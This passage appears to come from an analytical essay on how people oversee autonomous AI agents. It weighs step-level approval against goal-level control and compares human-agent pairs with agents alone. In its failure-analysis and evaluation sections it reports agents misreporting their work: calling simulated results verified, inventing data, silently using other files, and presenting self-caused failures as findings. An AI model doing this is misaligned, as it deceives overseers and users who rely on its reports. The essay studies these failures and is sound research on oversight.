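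In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents rarely acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one.

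The researchers then had Claude judge which safeguards could have detected each error and acted on it. These were some of the results:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Terms and scope of the task fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
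| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

These percentages are judgements about what might have worked, because nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. Human review may do better or worse than 33% in practice, since no people took part in the runs. The study also can't show how often an independent judge would raise a false alarm, because it left out successful runs. Many of the runs were short, despite the paper's title. The larger of its two main groups had a median of nine steps, so the findings may not apply to a two-hour job with 400 tool calls.

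### Skilled supervision or loss of control

Anthropic's researchers interpret the February figures as evidence that users change strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and a law requiring users to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

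The rise in interruptions is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Someone who approves everything automatically has no prompts left to refuse, so interrupting is their main way to object. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares are the same for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in about three turns out of 100. The study doesn't show how many turns needed them.

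A change in the number of interventions is also hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may fall because the agent needs less help, or rise because users are paying attention or have given it harder work.

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, gives more reason for concern. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer on a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they have too much to do, and also when they have so little to do that they become bored and complacent. An agent that is nearly always right leaves its supervisor with too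 little to do, while ten agents can leave them with too much. Having people approve every action again wouldn't solve this, since Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

A supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly if there is a reliable way to be alerted to problems. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can't ask about a problem it doesn't recognize. In 41 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent had received evidence against the error and never mentioned it. Tests and independent checks are more reliable because they don't depend on the agent recognizing its own errors. Programmers often have tests, but Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that checking an agent's work in law, medicine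 or finance may take significant effort.

Users who shift to monitoring can therefore supervise skillfully when turns are short or the work has good alarms. With a 45-second turn, the user soon sees the result and can correct it, which preserves some of the benefit of direct manipulation. During a 45-minute turn without alarms, a user who is busy with other agents has mostly given up control until the turn ends, even though the stop button still works.

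Users can recover some control by checking early. If the pattern Wang and colleagues found holds for a two-hour job, at least half of the errors that ruin it will occur in the first 24 minutes. Spending five minutes checking the agent's assumptions and early results at the half-hour mark could save most of the remaining run. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed began oversight even earlier, when they configured the agent and planned the work.

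## The argument that competitive agents must be autonomous

A five-minute check half an hour into a run costs little, but a rival company could skip it and save the five minutes. This points to an objection to building agents as supertools, which is that competition won't allow it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that doesn't wait for people gets more done per hour of human time.
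2. Buyers and developers choose agents on that basis.
3. Each supertool principle costs some of that output.
4. So agents built as supertools lose to agents that aren't.

If the argument is sound, supertool principles could be right for agents and still have little effect, because companies that followed them would lose their customers.

### Gwern's case against tool AI

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* made an earlier form of this argument, mostly with examples from before language-model agents existed. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal to keep AI safe by having it only supply information, while people approve and carry out every action. Karnofsky used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but lets the driver decide whether to take it. Gwern gives two reasons why such "Tool AIs" would lose to "Agent AIs".

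The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If people account for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. If they account for a share h of the time, the maximum speedup is 1/h. Removing people therefore becomes more valuable as the machine gets faster, and Gwern thinks it may be worthwhile to replace a person with an AI that is worse in many respects but much cheaper or quicker. Gwern adds that customers want to be at their destination, and that directions, like other advice, are only a substitute.

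The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict human moves in Go, but reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, since it can always limit itself to giving information and can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

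The point about intelligence has little bearing on supertools. Gwern's tool takes no actions, whereas the phone camera, Shneiderman's example of a supertool, focuses by itself. A company can also train a model by trial and error and still have the finished product ask before it deletes anything. Gwern's proof even supports the case for supertools. A coding agent with checkpoints, a list of changes and optional permission prompts can do whatever an agent without them can, because the user can turn the prompts off. It would do worse only if the controls hurt its performance even when nobody used them, or if users left them on when they would do better without them.

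The economic reason does apply, since a person who approves every action limits how much a faster agent can speed up the whole task, as Amdahl's law describes. Gwern acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### Output with and without waiting

Anthropic reports that auto mode users in its Team and Enterprise accounts ship about 25% more pull requests, which is the figure most relevant to the first premise. But these users chose the setting, and they may have been more productive already, since developers with the most work to hand over have the most to gain from dropping the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it allowed for this. It also concedes in *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* that pull requests alone are an incomplete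 measure of how fast developers work, though it considers them a close proxy for what teams care about.

Even if the whole 25% came from removing the wait for approval, Amdahl's law implies that waiting would have taken up only a fifth of the time behind each pull request, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. That gain is worth having, but the other four-fifths of the time would have gone to everything else. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The two figures cover different groups of users, but they suggest that uninterrupted time grew far more than output did.

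Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, provide better evidence. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared most of the changes after people adopted an AI tool with the output of similar developers a year earlier. These were the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output:

| Tool | Commits | Releases of finished software |
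|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion | +36% | +10% |
| Agents that the developer supervises | +109% | +20% |
| Agents that work unsupervised | +34% | Not reported |

Developers who adopted autocompletion, agents they monitor in real time, and unsupervised agents would have made about 180% more commits. The monitored agents accounted for the largest part of that gain, and the unsupervised ones added about as much as autocompletion. But the data end in December 2025, and later models are better suited to working alone. The two kinds of agent are also hard to separate, because products like Claude Code can run with or without supervision. Some of the gain may also reflect bursts of activity around the time of adoption, since developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits.

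Other research also finds gains from agents without isolating the effect of autonomy. LeadDev describes a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in changes that developers soon reversed. The study compared 24 companies with only eight others, and the two groups differed in whether they used the agent, not in how often it waited.

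The gains shrink on the way to finished software. Supervised agents increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next grows by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The constants come from fitting the model to autocompletion. If A becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and the result is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. So even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59% if people did no more work there. Applying the formula at all five steps between lines of code and releases reduces the gain to about 9%. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and agents exceed its predictions because they also help with later stages.

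An agent that doesn't wait writes more code per hour of human time, but much of the extra code then waits for a person to review it. Gwern could reply that this is a reason to take people out of the later stages too. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as tools take over more of those stages.

### Overnight runs and the 10,000 agents

The case for the first premise is much stronger when nobody is available to answer the agent's questions. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had stopped at 10:05 p.m. to ask permission to run a script, it would have sat idle until morning, whereas the same request during the day might have delayed it by a minute.

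Nuro uses these overnight runs to improve scores on tests of its driving software. The agent studies the errors, proposes a change, runs experiments, uses the score to check whether the change helped, and tries again. Another Nuro team uses agents to reduce a program's memory use. At Adobe, according to Anthropic, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Anthropic picked these customers to advertise auto mode, so the examples show what is possible but are weak evidence of typical use.

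OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is the extreme case. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching unlimited speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved in September 2026 that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine a second. A person who spent five seconds approving each message would have needed 156 days without sleep, even without checking the code the agents ran. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the run in the "millions of dollars", so making the agents wait for approval would have wasted expensive computers as well as time.

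People could not control each step here, but they made many of the large decisions. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* accurately describes the agents as both autonomous and under the mathematicians' direction.

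The task also suited agents that nobody could watch, because they worked in isolation with a stored copy of the internet and a wrong proof harms no one. Another 17 hours of work produced a version of the proof that a computer could check line by line, and few of the jobs companies want done can be checked that well.

### What buyers choose

Programmers have taken up agents quickly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Between January and the middle of 2026, the share using Claude Code rose from 18% to 39%, and the share using Codex rose from 3% to 16%. The share using GitHub Copilot, which began as an autocompletion tool, fell from 29% to 21% over a year.

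Developers may have switched products for a better model or a lower price rather than for autonomy. Copilot now includes agents too, and Cursor, which had a capable agent throughout, fell from 18% to 12%. The clearest sign that developers dislike waiting is how they set up the products they already have. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with prompts off even before auto mode became the default.

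The heaviest users also delegate more tasks at once. Cursor found that 86.6% of its most active users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. But conversations in which people returned to the agent more often were also more likely to produce accepted code. About a third of the one-turn conversations with Cursor's cloud agents led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those, so roughly 22% of the conversations ended in accepted code. With twelve or more turns, the figure was at least 47%. This shows that many customers get useful work from agents that stop and wait for them. It doesn't prove that returning to the agent helps, because people may abandon conversations that start badly, and twelve turns take more of their time than one.

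Companies are more cautious than individual programmers. Anthropic delayed making auto mode the default for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. It planned to switch them within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to email them before the change. Although the delay lasted only a few months, Anthropic would have had no reason for it if it had thought its customers cared only about output.

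Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations for the consultancy McKinsey (*The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were using agents beyond the trial stage, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. If agents gave adopters a decisive advantage, smaller companies would have a strong reason to adopt them too, although about a fifth of all respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI.

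The same survey found that 80% of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. The 37% covers every kind of AI, and companies already in that group may have made larger profits than before, so the figure doesn't refute the first premise. But it weakens the second, which depends on competition rewarding buyers who choose on output, because most companies can't yet see that reward in their accounts. For now, they seem to be buying agents because employees like them and because they expect profits later.

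### The cost of each principle

The supertool principles impose very different burdens, but the third premise treats them as one. In the earlier two-hour run of 400 tool calls, suppose a person needs five seconds to read and answer a request, the agent waits a minute for each answer, and 7.2% of its actions would leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's figures for Codex.

| Feature | Principle it serves | Person's attention | Agent's waiting |
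|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at each edit | Reversibility | None unless something goes wrong | Almost none |
| List of changed files | Feedback | Seconds for the names | None |
| Stop button | Control | None unless the person uses it | None |
| Approval of one plan | Predictability and control | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Sandbox, with a request for each action outside it | Predictability | About 2 minutes, plus setting up | About 29 minutes |
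| Approval of every action | Control | 33 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Approving every action more than quadruples the length of the run, while the first three features add almost no time. A seller could include all three and a sandbox without giving competitors much of an advantage, so the premise is true mainly of step-level control.

The table doesn't include the time a person spends reading the agent's feedback. The agent can produce feedback easily, but reviewing every changed line in this example took four hours. Customers of a supertool or a competitor can skip that reading, and they take the same risk if they do.

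Reversibility does little to reduce an agent's usefulness when it means being able to undo mistakes, but forbidding irreversible actions can reduce it considerably, as Kang and colleagues' customer-service simulations showed. Predictability, at least in the sense of knowing beforehand whether the agent will succeed, might be the principle that most hurts competitiveness. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a company that put consistency first might have to sell a less capable model. The sandbox in the table sets known bounds on what the agent can affect, with a much smaller loss of usefulness.

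### Undo as a reason to allow more autonomy

For reversibility, the opposite of the third premise may even be true, because people can leave an agent alone more readily if they can repair what it does. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he weighs the time he saves against what the agent might get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

A hypothetical example shows how undo changes that calculation. Suppose approving an action takes a minute, and one action in a thousand would destroy data that takes 40 hours to recreate. The expected loss is 2,400 minutes ÷ 1,000, or 2.4 minutes per action, so a reviewer has to catch at least 42% of the mistakes for review to save time. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6%. If a backup cuts the repair to 30 minutes, the expected loss falls to 0.03 minutes per action, and even a perfect reviewer would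 spend more time than they saved.

Current practice fits this reasoning. Auto mode's check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets most others through. Three customers also keep step-level control over actions they can't easily undo and give it up for the rest. Kunsman goes back to checking each call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer runs three or four agents at once in auto mode, but reads each review that Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

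Undo may also help explain why agents spread first among programmers, who can use Git to discard an agent's overnight work if it is bad. Programming also suits language models because the work is text and tests can check it, so undo is not the whole explanation. But a company that wants to sell autonomous agents to hospitals or accountants would probably gain more customers by offering dependable undo than it would lose because of the cost of building it.

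### Carrying out a task and choosing the aim

"Autonomy" can mean freedom in how to carry out a task or freedom in what to aim for. Nearly all the evidence for the first premise concerns freedom in how to carry out a task. Nuro's engineers choose the score that an agent tries to raise overnight, and OpenAI's researchers chose the equations. Both let the agents choose their own methods, including many intermediate goals, and the agents achieved far more than they could have with a person approving each step.

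Agents free to choose their own aims have done much worse, as the loss-making online businesses at Andon Labs and the false invoices at Bottleneck Labs showed. These results don't show that such agents can never compete, because Andon Labs' figures cover only three days, new human-run businesses often lose money too, and better models may get different results. But so far, a company that had people set the aims and limits would have given up very little.

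The argument therefore supports goal-level control more than it supports removing control. It shows that a seller who requires step-level approval for everything will probably lose customers, as Anthropic evidently concluded when it changed its default, but not that a seller loses anything by letting users set the aim, enforce limits, see what changed and undo it. The hard cases are those where an agent's intermediate goals have serious effects of their own. For example, an agent told to cut a company's cloud costs might decide to delete old backups, and the user who set that aim would still want to decide whether to accept this way of reaching it.

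### Liability and regulation

Buyers choose agents on output alone only to the extent that they don't have to pay for the damage those agents cause. If a clinic's agent leaks medical records, the clinic has still saved staff time, while the patients suffer most of the harm. A law that made the clinic pay for that harm would give it a reason to prefer an agent with tighter limits, even a slower one. If the law made the agent's maker pay, the maker would have a reason to build those limits in.

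Nuro is an example of how such pressure can work inside a company. Its engineers hated approving prompts, but the company couldn't let them skip permissions altogether because of the security and legal risks. Before auto mode existed, one engineer built a substitute that sent each action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. Concern about risk created demand for a product that requests approval less often and for more important actions, rather than a return to approving every action.

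Regulation could also remove the competitive disadvantage. If every seller has to provide recoverable deletion or a stop button that works without the model's cooperation, none of them loses customers to a rival by doing so. Going by the table above, these rules would be a small burden. Requiring users to approve every action would be very burdensome, and people who answer approval prompts for hours catch very few of the dangerous actions.

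Gwern would expect the pressure to persist despite such rules, because they will never cover every buyer. Gwern's main example is military drones, where operators under pressure increasingly approved whatever the system proposed. An army can't count on its enemy to wait for a person's approval, whereas a regulated bank can wait without falling behind if its competitors have to wait too.

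## Whether people and agents together do better than agents alone

The time an agent spends waiting for a person is a loss only if the person's answer doesn't improve the result. If people improve what agents produce, some of the waiting that the argument from competition counts as a loss is worthwhile, and a company that removes people from the process is selling a worse product.

### What to compare

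A job can go to a person alone, an agent alone, or both together, and these arrangements can differ in quality, duration and human effort. Suppose that out of 100 jobs an agent gets 60 right, a person gets 80, and the two together get 70. The pair does better than the agent alone but worse than the person alone. It may still be the best choice if it needs ten minutes of the person's time per job instead of two hours.

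Few studies compare a person and an agent working together with each of them working alone. Tests of agents usually compare the pair only with the agent, while studies of productivity compare it only with the person. Results from older kinds of AI give little reason to assume that the pair will do better. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, cite a large body of research in which people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, because people relied on the AI too much or too little.

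### Sharing a workspace with GPT-4o

An early test with language-model agents was more encouraging. For *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a workspace in which a person and an agent could edit the same document and message each other at any time. Ninety-nine people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, split equally between planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. Users then compared the joint result with what an agent had produced alone from the same opening request.

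Users preferred the joint result 86% of the time for trips, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. The last figure is the least certain (confidence interval 53% to 79%). The users also seem to have been judging work they had helped to shape, which probably favoured the joint result. The agent working alone was also at a disadvantage because it never learned what the user had left out of the request, but people leave things out in ordinary use too, so that part of the gain is real.

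In the best sessions, the person and the agent divided the work according to their expertise. In data analysis, the agent wrote and ran most of the code while the person thought of new questions, and satisfaction averaged 4.06 out of 5. It averaged 3.06 on related-work tasks. Those users knew their field and had firm views on how to organise the papers, so they often had to instruct the agent step by step.

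Users also kept some direct manipulation. Between 21% and 32% of their actions changed the workspace itself, and most of the rest were messages to the agent. In a further test, professionals used the same agent in two versions of the workspace. One made them take turns with the agent, and the other let them step in at any time. For trip planning, 70% preferred the second version. A company could have made that improvement without a better model.

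### Where a partner made the work worse

Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with a language model playing the user. The model had information about the user's wishes that the agent lacked, and each pair had 30 steps to finish. Pairs finished less often than agents working alone, but the work they did finish usually scored higher.

The published scores cover only finished work. Multiplying each one by the share of tasks finished counts an unfinished task as zero, and makes the partner look less helpful. These are the results for the better of two collaborative designs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

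| Task | Model | Agent alone | With simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Trip planning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Related work | GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Related work | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Data analysis | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Data analysis | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.35 |

All four models in the experiment scored lower on data analysis with a partner, though for some the difference was tiny. With the simpler collaborative design, even the analyses that GPT-4o finished were worse, with their score falling from 0.41 to 0.31. Many of the failures came from poor communication. Agents ignored messages, so the simulated user repeated them, and the pair ran out of steps. Real participants always made sure they got a finished result.

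In the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues, real people did similar harm, often spoiling plans that were already good. In both cases, the partner was most likely to do harm where the agent needed little help. An agent analysing data can find most of what it needs in the table, but an agent planning a trip to Japan can't tell from the request that the traveller hates museums.

### A better-informed partner or a cleverer one

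An experiment with Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the earlier tests of oversight displays, gives a rough idea of which kind of help matters. Mozannar and colleagues ran the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, the set of general-assistant tasks, with two simulated users. One used GPT-4o, the same model as the agent, and had a human-written plan for each question. The other used o4-mini, a stronger model, and had no extra information. Both could comment on the agent's plan, help when asked, and answer the question themselves if the agent gave up.

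| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% |
| Agent with the cleverer user | 42.6% |
| Agent with the informed user | 51.9% |

The informed user added 21.6 points, although the agent asked it for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of this gain may have come from the user doing the job instead of helping with it. The gain was about 35 tasks, and the user supplied the final answer in 18% of all tasks, or about 29. In up to 6% of the tasks that the agent answered, the user had also accidentally revealed the right answer.

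The cleverer user's contribution was easier to replace. When the researchers ran the agent itself on o4-mini, without a user, it scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. The two sets may not be equally hard, but upgrading the agent seems to have helped about as much as giving it a cleverer user.

Neither pair came close to the score of people working alone, who get about 92% of GAIA questions right. The reason to use a pair in 2025 was therefore that it took less human effort. Newer agents are much better at such tasks, so a human partner can improve their results less.

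Twelve real people also tried Magentic-UI, in a study that didn't measure whether they improved its results. They often edited its plans to add their own preferences, and some corrected its mistakes, such as the assumption that a user lived outside Washington state. But one participant saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Time spent checking

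In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared people and agents on the same 16 tasks, which ranged from checking attendance records to designing a company's web page. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hired three qualified freelancers for each task and gave all 16 tasks to four agents: ChatGPT agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

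Agents took at least 88% less time than people and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some invented data to make a result look plausible. Others couldn't read a file the user had supplied and used a different one without saying so. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, which people did by looking at the screen and adjusting the design.

By these figures, an agent would finish a freelancer's 100-minute job in 12 minutes, so a person could spend up to 88 minutes checking and repairing the result before the pair became slower than the freelancer. Whether the repairs take that long depends on how easily the person can find the data the agent invented.

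The freelancers' own use of AI suggests that checking its work can use up all the time it saves. They could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their activities involved AI. They were 24.3% more efficient when they fitted AI into their usual way of working, but 17.7% slower when they handed work over to it, mostly because they spent time verifying and debugging. The freelancers chose when to hand work over, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

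In a METR trial in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's follow-up, with tools from late 2025, suggested that AI sped developers up. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the new results unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger. The original slowdown is best read as a finding about early-2025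 tools used by people who knew their code very well. Both trials compared people working with and without AI, but neither had an agent work alone, so they don't show whether adding a person improves an agent's work.

### How much the person's expertise matters

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds that it makes quite a large difference who is using an agent, which suggests that people contribute something to its work. The study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce.

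The strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. The comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software job:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
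| Troubled sessions that users abandoned | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Most of the benefit came from knowing the subject reasonably well, and deep mastery added little. Being a programmer mattered less than understanding the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. Both groups improved over the seven months, but the gap stayed the same.

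The same model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, which may exaggerate the connection between them. A user who asks for specific tests looks like an expert and also creates the evidence needed to count a success as verified. The gap in partial success is less open to this objection and is still about 14 points. But every session involved a person, so we can't tell from them how Claude would have done alone. A novice's vague instructions might even lead to worse results than no further instructions.

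One prompt from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, while a novice's led to about five, so expertise didn't mean doing more of the work by hand. This fits Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can rise together, since the people who directed Claude best also got it to do the most. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, which fits goal-level control.

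### Epoch AI's test on its own work

By late 2026, agents were good enough for employers to ask whether they still needed people. Epoch AI tried to find out by giving agents work its own staff do. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

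Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Epoch's marking scheme, with 65% of the points. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this result as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned the easier points. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

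The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

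In November, Hong repeated the test on six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model's review of its own draft is a poor substitute for an editor's.

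Epoch's results show that its staff would still have had plenty to correct. They don't show how long the corrections would take, or whether a draft worth 82% of the marks saves an employee any time. A cluttered chart might need only a few deletions, but an experiment with the wrong settings has to be run again.

### Whether the human contribution shrinks

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before they try to build autonomous ones. They give three main reasons. Language models make things up, and a person can correct them during the work. Instructions are often ambiguous, and a person can clarify them. The law doesn't hold an agent accountable, but a human supervisor can take responsibility. They want progress in AI measured by how well systems work with people rather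 than how independent they are.

The obvious objection is that people will have fewer mistakes to correct as models improve, and at some point their corrections will introduce more errors than they remove. Zou and colleagues partly allow for this, since they argue against full autonomy "at this stage of development". They also concede that evaluations of human-agent systems usually ignore the burden on the person, and that simulated users behave less variedly than real ones. Both points apply to some of the best results for collaboration.

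There is good evidence that one part of the human contribution shrinks as agents improve. In the Magentic-UI test, a cleverer partner improved results about as much as a model upgrade. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a person is better than the agent only at something the agent can learn, that advantage will probably not last.

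Even a more capable model lacks information about what the user wants unless somebody supplies it. That is why clarifying questions helped 2026 models so much on the software jobs adapted from Upwork. A later model may need fewer questions, or find some of the answers in the client's old emails, so supplying this information may take much less of a person's time, but it still has to come from the client.

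The accountability argument doesn't depend on how good models are, but it has the same weakness as permission prompts, because naming a responsible person doesn't give them much control.

### Helping with the work and overseeing it

A person can improve an agent's work, and can also decide what the work is for and whether to accept it. Most of these experiments measure only the improvement. GAIA's questions have fixed answers, so the researchers had defined success before the agent started, and a person could only help the agent find the right answer.

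Suppose a charity can afford to keep only one of its two programmes, and an agent compares them better than any trustee could. The trustees' comments might make the comparison worse. But the trustees would still have to make the choice, because it depends on whom the charity most wants to help, and a better comparison can't settle that. If they let the agent choose, they give up control over the charity's aim, however good the agent's reasoning is.

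Average quality can also hide the value of preventing a rare disaster. Suppose an agent working alone gets 950 of 1,000 jobs right, but one of its 50 failures deletes the customer database. Adding a reviewer who sometimes interferes unnecessarily reduces the number of correct jobs to 940 but prevents the deletion. Most companies would want to keep the reviewer despite the lower average.

But that reviewer has to notice the deletion in time, and many wouldn't, since testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands. A person who neither improves the work nor catches serious errors adds only delay, unless they decide what the agent should aim for. A company that keeps people for oversight should therefore test whether they catch planted errors, as Anthropic did, because comparing average quality won't measure this.

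The two roles also need different controls. A helper can mostly wait for the agent's questions, but an overseer who waits will miss the mistakes the agent doesn't recognise. Even with the informed user, Magentic-UI got almost half its tasks wrong and asked for help in only a tenth of them.
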